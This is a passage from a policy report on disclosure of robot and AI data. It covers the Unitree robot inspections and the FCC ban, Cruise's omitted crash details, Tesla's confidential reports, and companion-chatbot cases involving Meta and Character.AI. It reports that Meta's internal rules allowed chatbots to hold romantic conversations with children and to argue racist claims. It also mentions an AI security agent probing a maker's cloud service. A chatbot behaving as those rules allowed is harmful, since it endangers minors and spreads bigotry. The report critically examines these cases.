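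Encryption also creates a legal problem for researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and a robot's software is such a work. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and since 2015 these have included good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. That exemption covers the search for security flaws, but it fits less well when a researcher wants to know what a robot reports to its maker, because the reporting may be an intended feature. It also doesn't cover distributing tools for breaking the lock, which other researchers may need to check a result.

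In a second experiment, Mayoral-Vilches ran an AI security agent on the G1 and had it look for weaknesses in Unitree's cloud service. He says the agent tampered with nothing, and the companion paper says the team chose not to log in with credentials found on the robot. They had reason to be careful, since owning the robot gives no rights over the maker's servers, and entering them without authorization can be a crime, even for research.

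### Where inspection stops

Inspection can show which files a robot stores, which programs it runs and, with enough access, what data it sends. It can also reveal some physical risks, such as how hard the robot's arm hits.

Mayoral-Vilches could not trace the data beyond the server. He could see a battery reading leave the robot, but not who at Unitree looked at it, how long the company kept it or whether it passed the data to anyone else. He argues that Chinese law could compel the company to hand data to the state, which is a reason for concern but not evidence that it has happened.

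Inspecting a robot also doesn't reveal the maker's test results or accident record. If a G1 had nearly injured someone in Unitree's workshop, the robot a researcher inspects would hold no trace of it, and American law doesn't require companies to report near misses with humanoids. Buyers can't inspect prototypes at all. Findings about a robot on sale can go out of date overnight if the maker changes its software. A ten-minute recording can't show what the robot would send if someone at the company requested video.

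### The American ban on new foreign models

In a public notice on 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. The addition covers robots like the G1, and was made partly because of what outside researchers had found. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the country, and equipment on the list cannot get a new authorization. The measure took effect immediately, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

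The FCC acted under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which requires it to list equipment once national security agencies determine that it poses such a risk. A group of agencies convened by the White House had sent that determination the day before.

Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* sets out the definition, which covers mobile ground robots over 4.4 pounds that have a sensor, a network connection and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection. It includes humanoids, robot dogs and any robot vacuum cleaners that meet these criteria, but excludes fixed industrial arms, medical robots and vehicles that other rules cover. A robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. The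 rule therefore applies to an American company that builds its robots in Canada. The notice does not name Unitree or any other robot maker. The rule treats all foreign countries alike, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that observers widely understand it to be aimed at China.

The agencies' two main reasons were that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy and defence, and that networked robots could let hostile actors spy on Americans or take over the machines. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* reports that the agencies cited the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, the apparent backdoor in a robot dog and a weakness discovered in early 2026 that exposed cameras and microphones on thousands of household robots. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots,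 power inverters to covered list* adds that the Go1 had turned up on the networks of universities including MIT and Princeton.

The ban applies only to new models, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Owners can keep their robots, shops can keep selling models the FCC has already authorized, and the ban does not restrict what federal agencies buy. The Department of War can also exempt a robot or a class of robots, and Conventus Law, a legal publisher, reports that these exemptions have no expiry date.

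Chen (2026) reports in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* that Chinese robot makers were still working out what the announcement meant for them a few days later. In September, Unitree was still showing the G1 at the IFA electronics fair in Berlin.

### Whether anyone learns more

The listing itself does not require companies to disclose anything. A company that gives up on the American market can keep its records private, and a company that builds its robots in the United States can avoid the ban without showing anyone what data the robots transmit. A robot assembled in the United States from American parts could have the same Bluetooth flaw as the G1 and still be sold.

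A company that seeks an exemption must disclose records, but only to the government. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, a law firm's briefing, says that applicants must provide extensive documents on their ownership, investors, supply chain and manufacturing, along with a plan, with dates, to start or expand production in the United States. National Law Review interprets the process as focused more on manufacturing commitments than on a technical security audit. The Department of War may learn who owns the factory without learning what the robot's microphones pick up. Even Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, a think-tank article that welcomes the measure as mainly a security action, acknowledges that it also serves as industrial policy.

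A separate FCC proposal from the same month might do more for transparency by requiring companies to disclose bills of materials, which list a device's hardware and software components. Mayoral-Vilches had to examine the G1's internals to discover that it ran a version of a common robotics program that had been unsupported since May 2023. Any buyer could have learned this from a published list of components. The list would not have shown where the robot sends its data, however, and the FCC might decide not to publish the lists.

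The same proposal would cut from 4,000 to 40 the number of foreign robots that may enter the country without authorization for research and development. A teardown needs only one robot, so a laboratory with an import allowance could continue. Laboratories that rely on ordinary dealers may find no new foreign models to buy. Researchers in Europe could still get them.

An FCC waiver allows software updates for robots already in use until at least 1 January 2029, because robots that could not be patched would be easier to attack. An update could also change what data a robot sends to its maker, and the waiver gives owners no way to find out without another inspection.

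## Cruise and Tesla: crash evidence held by the maker of a driverless car

Driverless cars don't look or talk like people, but they have the longest record of mandatory reporting of any advanced robots. Their makers have had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021. In one concluded case of withheld evidence, Cruise, a San Francisco company controlled by General Motors (GM), left the worst part of a crash out of its first reports, and three authorities later penalized it for the omission.

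Much of what follows comes from a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published, and filed with a California regulator. The lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They did not interview the regulators, and they represented GM as well as Cruise. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's.

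### The collision and who knew about it

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The police later concluded that the Nissan's driver, who fled, was mostly at fault. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over the woman before it stopped.

The car then started moving again. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had not detected a person underneath, so the car tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision. It dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour.

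A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that night. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, an engineering director, told colleagues on an internal channel that the car had apparently moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

Cruise's press staff had been telling reporters that the car stopped completely right after hitting the pedestrian. The company's leaders considered correcting this statement but decided against it, and the press staff kept giving reporters the false account into the afternoon. The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". He was probably right about the law, but having no obligation to share information did not entitle Cruise to give reporters a false account.

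### What Cruise showed each authority

The best evidence was a 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras. Cruise's staff planned to play it for officials on 3 October, letting it "speak for itself", and then answer any questions. Wood was to stream it from his home computer, which had a poor internet connection.

Cruise representatives met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, at 10:30 a.m. While they were preparing, a company lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and they had drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. At the meeting, the crash video kept freezing. At least two participants recalled that Wood also paused it at the moment of impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA asked for a copy of the video as the meeting ended,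 and Cruise sent the full version at 1:40 p.m.

An hour after the NHTSA meeting began, Cruise briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its driverless permits. The two sides still disagree about what the officials saw. The DMV wrote in its later suspension order that the footage ended when the car first stopped (order attached to California Public Utilities Commission, 2023). Most of the Cruise employees who remembered the video said that Wood had played all of it, though one agreed with the DMV. A forensic examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought he had probably played the full video but that the bad connection may well have hidden the end. Either way, nobody told the DMV that the car had dragged the woman. Two employees later told the lawyers they had heard that a colleague was relieved after the meeting that the officials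 hadn't noticed.

The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in California, heard about the crash by telephone from a Cruise representative, who did not mention the dragging. The representative recalled offering to show the video, but the commission's analyst swore that he had not. At the mayor's office, Cruise played the video over another unreliable connection and again waited for questions.

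At the last meeting, with the city's transport agency, police and fire department, the video ran smoothly. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. This counts against the theory that the company planned to hide the dragging from every official, especially as its executives regarded the transport agency as an adversary. The exchange also suggests that anyone who saw the whole video could hardly miss what had happened. One Cruise employee, watching it for the first time, compared the moment the car moved again to a "jolt of lightning".

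### The written reports

Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, filed at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, omitted the dragging, which a bad connection cannot explain. NHTSA asks on its crash form for details from before, during and after a crash. The paralegal who drafted the report said he hadn't known about the dragging, but his supervisor, a lawyer who suggested changes to the draft, knew that the car had moved again.

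A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the woman's condition. The reply covered only her condition, but he took it to mean there was nothing new. He then told NHTSA there were no updates and repeated the original account. No lawyer appears to have read this report before he filed it. Some employees believed NHTSA wanted only a notice that a crash had occurred, but the employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system disagreed, and so did Quinn Emanuel. Cruise described the dragging in an update on 3 November, after GM had pressed it to.

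By then the regulators had found out about the dragging themselves. NHTSA learned of it from the video, and the DMV learned of it from another government agency, which a spokesperson identified to CalMatters (2023) as NHTSA. The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October. The Public Utilities Commission got it on 19 October, two weeks after formally requesting it. In the written answers that came with the video, Cruise said that the car had pulled over but not that the woman was underneath. The public had first read about the dragging on 6 October in Forbes, which quoted a local politician.

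On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It cited the car's behaviour and an omission that had made it harder for officials to judge whether the cars were safe.

### The penalties

| Authority | Sum | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 | Give the commission and NHTSA reports on collisions in California |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Submit a plan to correct its crash reporting; report every 90 days on mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks; meet NHTSA quarterly |
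| US Attorney's Office, November 2024 | $500,000 | Cooperate with investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year |

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) accused Cruise of withholding the full facts for 15 days and then misleading the public with a blog post that claimed it had shared them "proactively". Under the commission's rules, a company can break the law by omitting an essential fact even if it did not intend to mislead anyone. Cruise offered to pay $75,000, but a commission judge asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise eventually paid that amount, the maximum for that offence. The city's transport agency had also wanted an independent investigation, but according to SFist (2024), the commission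 declined and relied on the report Cruise had paid for. The article also reports that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, nearly four times the three penalties combined.

NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a negotiated settlement, covers all the crash reports that Cruise had filed up to that point. Cruise reviewed its old reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The order's basic two-year term ended in late September 2026 unless NHTSA extended it by up to a year.

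In January 2024, lawyers at Quinn Emanuel wrote that the evidence they had reviewed did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. But ten months later, Cruise signed a deferred prosecution agreement in which it accepted responsibility for filing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Under the agreement, prosecutors charged the company but would hold off on a trial for three years while it met their conditions.

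The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Companies sometimes admit charges to avoid the risk of a trial, so Cruise's admission doesn't prove what any individual was thinking. But the prosecutors' account is more credible on intent than a review by the company's own lawyers, because prosecutors could compel evidence and had no reason to protect Cruise. The prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for publishing that review and for sharing some legally privileged documents, which a company can normally withhold even from a court.

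The fines were small compared with the other consequences. Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023. GM replaced nearly all of the management and laid off almost a quarter of the staff, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing its cost and growing competition, and later absorbed the rest into its own driver-assistance work. The crash was probably not the only reason, since robotaxis had already cost GM billions of dollars, but Cruise never recovered its lead in San Francisco.

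### Why the omission did not last

Cruise's false report failed because NHTSA already had the video. If Cruise had held the only copy, the official account might still be that a human driver threw a woman in front of a robotaxi and the robotaxi stopped. Investigators could have found traces on the street, and one Cruise engineer noticed that outsiders might work out the robotaxi's second movement by comparing two videos, one of them already on social media. But someone would first have had to suspect that the robotaxi moved again after stopping.

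The video alone would not have been enough either. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy an hour before filing a report that contradicted it, and Cruise staff later defended the report partly by saying that NHTSA had the video. That defence failed because the form required Cruise to describe what happened after the crash, and leaving that out was itself an offence. It might have worked if the law had punished only false statements, because most of what Cruise wrote was true.

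A reporting duty needs both a penalty for omissions and a copy of the evidence outside the company's control. Without the copy, a company can expect to get away with leaving something out, even if omissions are punishable. The penalty is also necessary because officials who have the copy may know what happened but have no power to make the company explain it. The same problem will arise with the incident reports that new laws require from AI developers, who usually keep their logs on their own servers.

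### NHTSA's crash reporting order

Cruise broke a reporting duty under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in June 2021. The order applies to companies that NHTSA names and covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as Cruise's, do all the driving. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human has to supervise it. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software switched itself off just before impact.

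When Cruise filed its reports, a company had to report a specified crash within one day of learning of it and update the report on the tenth day. It also had to file another update the following month if it had learned anything important. NHTSA can impose a civil penalty for each day a company fails to comply.

An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 relaxed these rules. Companies now have five days to report the more serious crashes. They no longer have to file the automatic ten-day update, or report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed. They report minor crashes of driverless cars monthly, and only if the damage exceeds $1,000.

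The government argues that the old rules produced a lot of paperwork about minor damage and often made companies file before they knew what had happened. The second point has some merit, since a report on the first day is bound to contain guesses. But Cruise didn't need five days, because it knew about the dragging ten hours before it filed. It also had to repeat or correct its account in the ten-day report, and prosecutors later cited its failure to correct it.

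### Tesla's confidential narratives

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets, with personal details removed. A company can ask the agency to treat three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and a short narrative of what happened. NHTSA still receives all three, but the public file replaces the text with a notice that the entry may contain confidential business information.

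Tesla has used this option far more than other large companies, and for years it withheld nearly every narrative. It also withheld the narratives from the robotaxi service it launched in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, and they were still missing in early 2026. Waymo, its largest American rival in robotaxis, generally lets the public read its narratives. The rest of a Tesla entry can show when and where the crash happened, how fast the car was going, what it hit and how badly anyone was hurt. Without the narrative, a reader often can't tell whether the Tesla caused the crash or was stopped at a red light when another vehicle hit it.

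The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act for some of the withheld details. In June 2025 Tesla asked the court to keep them secret. It argued that rivals could use them to count the crashes associated with each version of its hardware and software and judge how quickly Tesla was improving. Tesla can also object that the public would misread the numbers, because its cars report crashes automatically over a mobile connection and it learns about many that a manufacturer with less connected cars would never hear about.

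The argument about rivals is reasonable for the software version but much weaker for the narrative. Waymo's engineers would learn almost nothing from reading that a car reversed into a parked van. The crash also happened on a public road, where the other driver, the police and passers-by could see it. As for misreading, someone who has only a count of crashes is more likely to misjudge Tesla than someone who can see that another driver caused half of them. NHTSA could publish the narrative and withhold the software version, or require companies to write a public summary that leaves out technical details.

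Tesla's legal position is stronger than its policy argument. Tesla routinely withholds crash narratives, which helps its case under the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling on food stamp records. The reporting form also has a confidentiality option, which looks a lot like an official assurance of privacy, and the 2025 amendment kept that option. NHTSA can reject a company's confidentiality claim, and Tesla can withdraw its own at any time. Either change would appear in the public file, which the agency updates about once a month.

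Unlike Cruise, Tesla included these facts in its reports to the regulator. Those who lose out are other road users, researchers comparing the safety of different systems, and cities deciding how to respond to robotaxis.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, before NHTSA issued its order, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The driver had been reaching for his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami.

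The plaintiffs wanted to know what the car had detected before the crash and how Autopilot had responded. Federal rules give outsiders access to some crash data. If a car has an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of readings such as speed and braking, its maker must ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available. But the recorder doesn't hold Autopilot's video or a record of what Autopilot detected on the road. The plaintiffs said that the Tesla had bundled this material into a file called a collision snapshot, sent it to the company's servers within minutes of the crash, and then deleted its own copy. They said Tesla told them for years that it did not have the data.

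Deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where it is, so the contents can stay on the chip until something overwrites them. In 2024 the plaintiffs brought in a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had long been taking data from wrecked Teslas. According to the Washington Post, he recovered the data from a copy of the memory of the car's Autopilot computer. The data showed that the car had uploaded the snapshot. Tesla then found the file on its own servers.

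Tesla denied hiding anything. Its lawyers said the company had honestly believed it did not have the file, but conceded that it had handled the matter clumsily. They also said the data helped Tesla's defence that the driver was pressing the accelerator and overriding the car's automatic braking. Tesla's failure to look in the right place is hard to excuse even if it was innocent, because the plaintiffs had been asking for the file for years and Tesla had designed the system that uploaded it.

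The jury heard about the missing data, but its verdict of 1 August 2025 was about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings to drivers. It found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs' lawyers believe the recovered data made a difference, though only the jurors can know how much.

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said on the day of the verdict that it would appeal. An appeals court could reduce the damages or order another trial without deciding whether Tesla withheld the snapshot deliberately.

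## Companion chatbots: Meta's internal rules, Character.AI and the regulators' demands

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out internal rules for what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's staff and contractors used it when building and training the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story.

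Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to praise a child's looks, including in an approved example involving an eight-year-old, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules also allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or to invent a disease for a living member of the British royal family as long as it added that the claim was untrue. They prohibited chatbots from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice. Meta noted in the document that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

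According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples about children were mistakes that contradicted the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them. The number of approvals makes his explanation harder to believe, although someone who signs off 200 pages may not have read every example closely.

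Meta revised the rules when it received the reporter's questions, slightly before Reuters made the rules public, though Senator Markey's office complained in a letter to Meta that the company had acted only afterward. Stone said that other passages Reuters had asked about remained unchanged. Meta declined to provide the updated document, so the public knows less about its current rules than about its old ones.

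### What users could see

The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots would flirt with teenagers or join them in sexual roleplay, and anyone with an account could have run a similar test. But testing could not show whether Meta had forbidden this behavior and failed to prevent it, or had allowed it. Failing to prevent it would be an engineering problem, while allowing it would be a decision that someone at the company was responsible for.

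Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, understands why Meta kept the document confidential but is frustrated by it, because such documents are some of the best descriptions of how a chatbot can be expected to behave. Meta had plausible reasons for secrecy. Competitors could learn from hundreds of worked examples, and people who want forbidden material could use them to find the limits. But neither reason applies to the rule about romantic conversations with children. Publishing that rule would have damaged users' trust in Meta without teaching competitors anything useful. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, so a company can disclose its general rules and stay in business, though these documents are less detailed than instructions for contractors.

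The leak did not show who had proposed the passages about children or how long they had applied. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) gave Meta until 19 September 2025 to produce every draft and final version of the standards, its enforcement manuals and a list of known gaps. Meta is not legally required to comply with a senator's letter unless a committee issues a subpoena. A committee that obtained the drafts would be freer to publish them than most federal agencies.

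Fox News reported that later Meta guidelines, on how chatbots should respond to requests involving child sexual exploitation, also leaked. Jeff Horwitz, who obtained the earlier standards for Reuters, had also broken the Facebook Papers story in 2021, according to *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025).

### The FTC's section 6(b) orders

On 11 September 2025, four weeks after the Reuters report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, announced that it was ordering seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The FTC has the power to demand company files, but its *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* gives media reports as the reason for the study. Commissioner Mark Meador cited the Reuters story in his statement, and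 Commissioner Melissa Holyoak mentioned reports that some companies' own employees might have warned them about the risk to young users.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, as set out in the U.S. Code, lets the agency require almost any business to answer specific questions in writing and under oath. The agency doesn't have to suspect the business of breaking the law. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FTC can go to federal court if a company refuses, and a company that finds the questions excessive can petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw them.

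The FTC (2025) sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Instagram belongs to Meta but received its own order, probably because the FTC did not require companies to seek answers from separately incorporated subsidiaries. The agency defined a companion product as any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. This definition covers ChatGPT. But the FTC did not send orders to smaller companies that specialize in companionship, such as Chai and Nomi.

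FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, the template for all seven, gave each company 45 days. Among other things, it required:

- monthly revenue from each product, and any connection the company had drawn between revenue and the time people spend chatting
- figures on use by age group, including how many minutes a day the heaviest users spend, and the 100 most popular characters
- every assessment of possible harm before and after release, the job titles of those who approved the launch, and any protective measures the company considered but rejected, with its reasons
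- an account of how the company decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations with minors, with statistics on how common they were
- all internal rules on what the chatbots may produce, whatever their date
- complaints from users, with identifying details removed, and all documents about concerns raised by employees or contractors.

The order's definition of documents includes drafts and earlier versions, so Meta had to hand over every version of its Content Risk Standards that it still had, unless the FTC agreed to narrow the order. The answers about rejected measures may be even more revealing, because a company that considered limiting how long teenagers could chat and then dropped the idea would have to say so under oath and explain why.

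But a company that never studied whether its chatbot made lonely teenagers lonelier can truthfully tell the FTC that it has no such research. The agency also told companies not to hand over the contents of users' communications where federal privacy law protects them, so it probably received few ordinary conversations. That spares users a serious intrusion, but the FTC must often rely on each company's description of what its chatbot told children.

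### What the FTC may publish

The FTC may publish information from a 6(b) study when that serves the public interest, but it may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. In the orders, it promised to report confidential information only in combined or anonymous form, and to give a company ten days' notice before disclosing anything the company had marked confidential. A parent might therefore learn that three of the seven companies had rejected some form of age check, but not which three.

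DLA Piper says the answers are not used for law enforcement, but the same statute lets the FTC share confidential information with federal and state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential and use it only for official purposes. A state attorney general might therefore see Character.AI's answers years before the public learns anything from them, if it ever does. Meador also said that targeted investigations could follow the study.

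These studies usually end in a staff report, which can take years. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported on 23 June 2026 that the chatbot study was still forthcoming. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex that the study could give legislators evidence in a debate centred on anecdotes and high-profile incidents. It would also inform the agency's enforcement, though he signalled that the FTC would be cautious at first. The FTC had apparently not published the report by early October 2026, more than a year after it sent the orders. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) describes a separate, more recent FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

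Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has been more open. In March 2026 it published a report that named Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI and covered the answers they had given it. According to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*, none of the four had meaningful age checks, and most did not refer users who talked about suicide or self-harm to a support service. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated moderation staff.

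Knowing that Nomi has no moderators would be useful to parents but would give a rival very little advantage. The Supreme Court's 2019 ruling on food stamp records would make it harder for an American agency to publish that fact if it had promised confidentiality.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that the company or other users have created. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that Character.AI lacked proper safeguards, that the relationship caused her son to withdraw from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

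Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Google had rehired both men in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. Google said that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing its AI model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

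In September 2025 Garcia told Congress that the platform had no way to notify an adult when a teenager spent too much time with a chatbot, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI*. She also told senators that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages, because Character Technologies claimed they were confidential trade secrets.

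If her account is right, the claim was weak. Chatbot replies may reveal something about how a model works, but any competitor can open an account and collect as many as it likes. Privacy is usually a much better reason to withhold someone's conversations. It is a weaker reason when the user has died and his mother is asking for them, although a teenager may well have wanted to keep some messages from his parents.

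The main ruling came in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech, which left the company free to raise the free speech argument again later. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* overstates this by describing her as rejecting the idea that free speech law protects such output. Conway also accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about defects in its design.

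The ruling also mattered for secrecy. If the company had won its free speech argument, the case might have ended before Garcia's lawyers could use discovery to demand internal records, such as safety tests and messages between engineers.

### How the settlement keeps records private

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims". The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The parties asked Judge Conway to pause the case while they drafted the documents, and she gave them 90 days. Law Street Media says that the companies committed to new safety features for users under 18, but outsiders cannot check that against the agreement because the parties did not disclose its terms. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations for users under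 18.

Because the case ended before trial, no jury saw whatever internal records Garcia's lawyers had obtained in discovery. After a settlement, lawyers often have to return or destroy their copies, and the agreement may also forbid them to discuss what they read. The public can read Garcia's allegations, but there is no trial record of what Character.AI knew about its effect on teenagers.

Families have good reasons to settle, since a trial would make them relive a child's death in public and they might lose. A company may settle even if its files contain nothing embarrassing, because trials are expensive and juries are unpredictable. But other parents, who would benefit from seeing the evidence, have no part in the negotiations. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, was pleased that the families had received "some small measure of justice" but warned against treating the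 settlement as an ending.

Six days after Conway's order, a lawyer at Normand, a firm that had represented Garcia, filed a Freedom of Information Act request with the FTC for records about AI-related harm to children. It covered the agency's risk assessments, its consultations with mental health experts and its communications with companies including Alphabet and Character Technologies. Law Street Media interprets the request as preparation for future lawsuits, in which plaintiffs would want to show that the companies could have foreseen the harm. The FTC can probably withhold the companies' confidential answers, and agencies can often withhold internal advice too.

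### State attorneys general

A private settlement does not prevent a state's attorney general from suing on the public's behalf. The day after the Garcia settlement became public, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies under state law. Attorneys general can also demand records before they sue. In August 2025, Texas's attorney general sent such demands to Character.AI and Meta while investigating whether they had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. That month, 44 attorneys general also wrote to the leading AI companies to condemn the rules that Reuters had reported. The letter warned the companies but did not require them to produce anything.

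New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta has made the most important records public. Attorney General Raúl Torrez filed it in December 2023, mainly over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. The state obtained internal emails and messages about chatbots through discovery, and some of them became public in a court filing in January 2026, shortly before the trial.

The documents showed that in early 2024 members of Meta's child-safety staff had objected to chatbots that could engage in romantic or sexual conversations. The state argued that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had nonetheless approved minors' access to companion chatbots and rejected parental controls. Meta accused the state of selecting documents misleadingly and said the same records showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. Much of the evidence is colleagues'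 accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted, which are weaker evidence than an instruction in his own words.

The leaked standards contained the rules and the names of the departments that approved them. The emails in the New Mexico filing also showed that employees had disagreed about the risk and that the dispute had reached the top of the company. Hawley had asked for this information, among other things, five months earlier. An attorney general can also settle, but an elected official who accuses a company of deceiving the public has more reason than a grieving family to insist that the evidence be released.

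### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its requirements apply without a lawsuit. It covers chatbots that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes ordinary customer service bots and some voice assistants.

The law requires operators to make clear that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a protocol to stop their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details on their websites.

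From 1 July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. As enacted in 2025, the law requires them to state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and to describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information about users, and the office must publish data from them on its website, so the public will learn much the same things as the office.

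Readers will not learn much from these figures, because the law does not require companies to report how many users they have or how often the chatbot failed to notice the danger. A chatbot that issued 50,000 referrals might be excellent at detecting danger, have many users or have many unhappy ones, and readers will find it hard to tell which. The law also does not require operators to publish their internal rules. They must take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for known minors or telling those minors to engage in sexual conduct, but a company could comply with every reporting duty and still keep a document like Meta's standards private. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits, and the auditors could have examined such a document, but legislators removed the requirement.

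Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives families another route to discovery.

Other states may follow California or go further. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports that legislators had introduced nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, favours transparency, targeted safeguards and tools for parents over age verification and blanket bans. She also warns that differing state laws could complicate compliance without protecting children. That is a fair concern about fifty different sets of design rules, but it is less persuasive against disclosure, since states could agree on a common form and a company has to count its crisis referrals only once.

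### China's rules on humanlike interaction services

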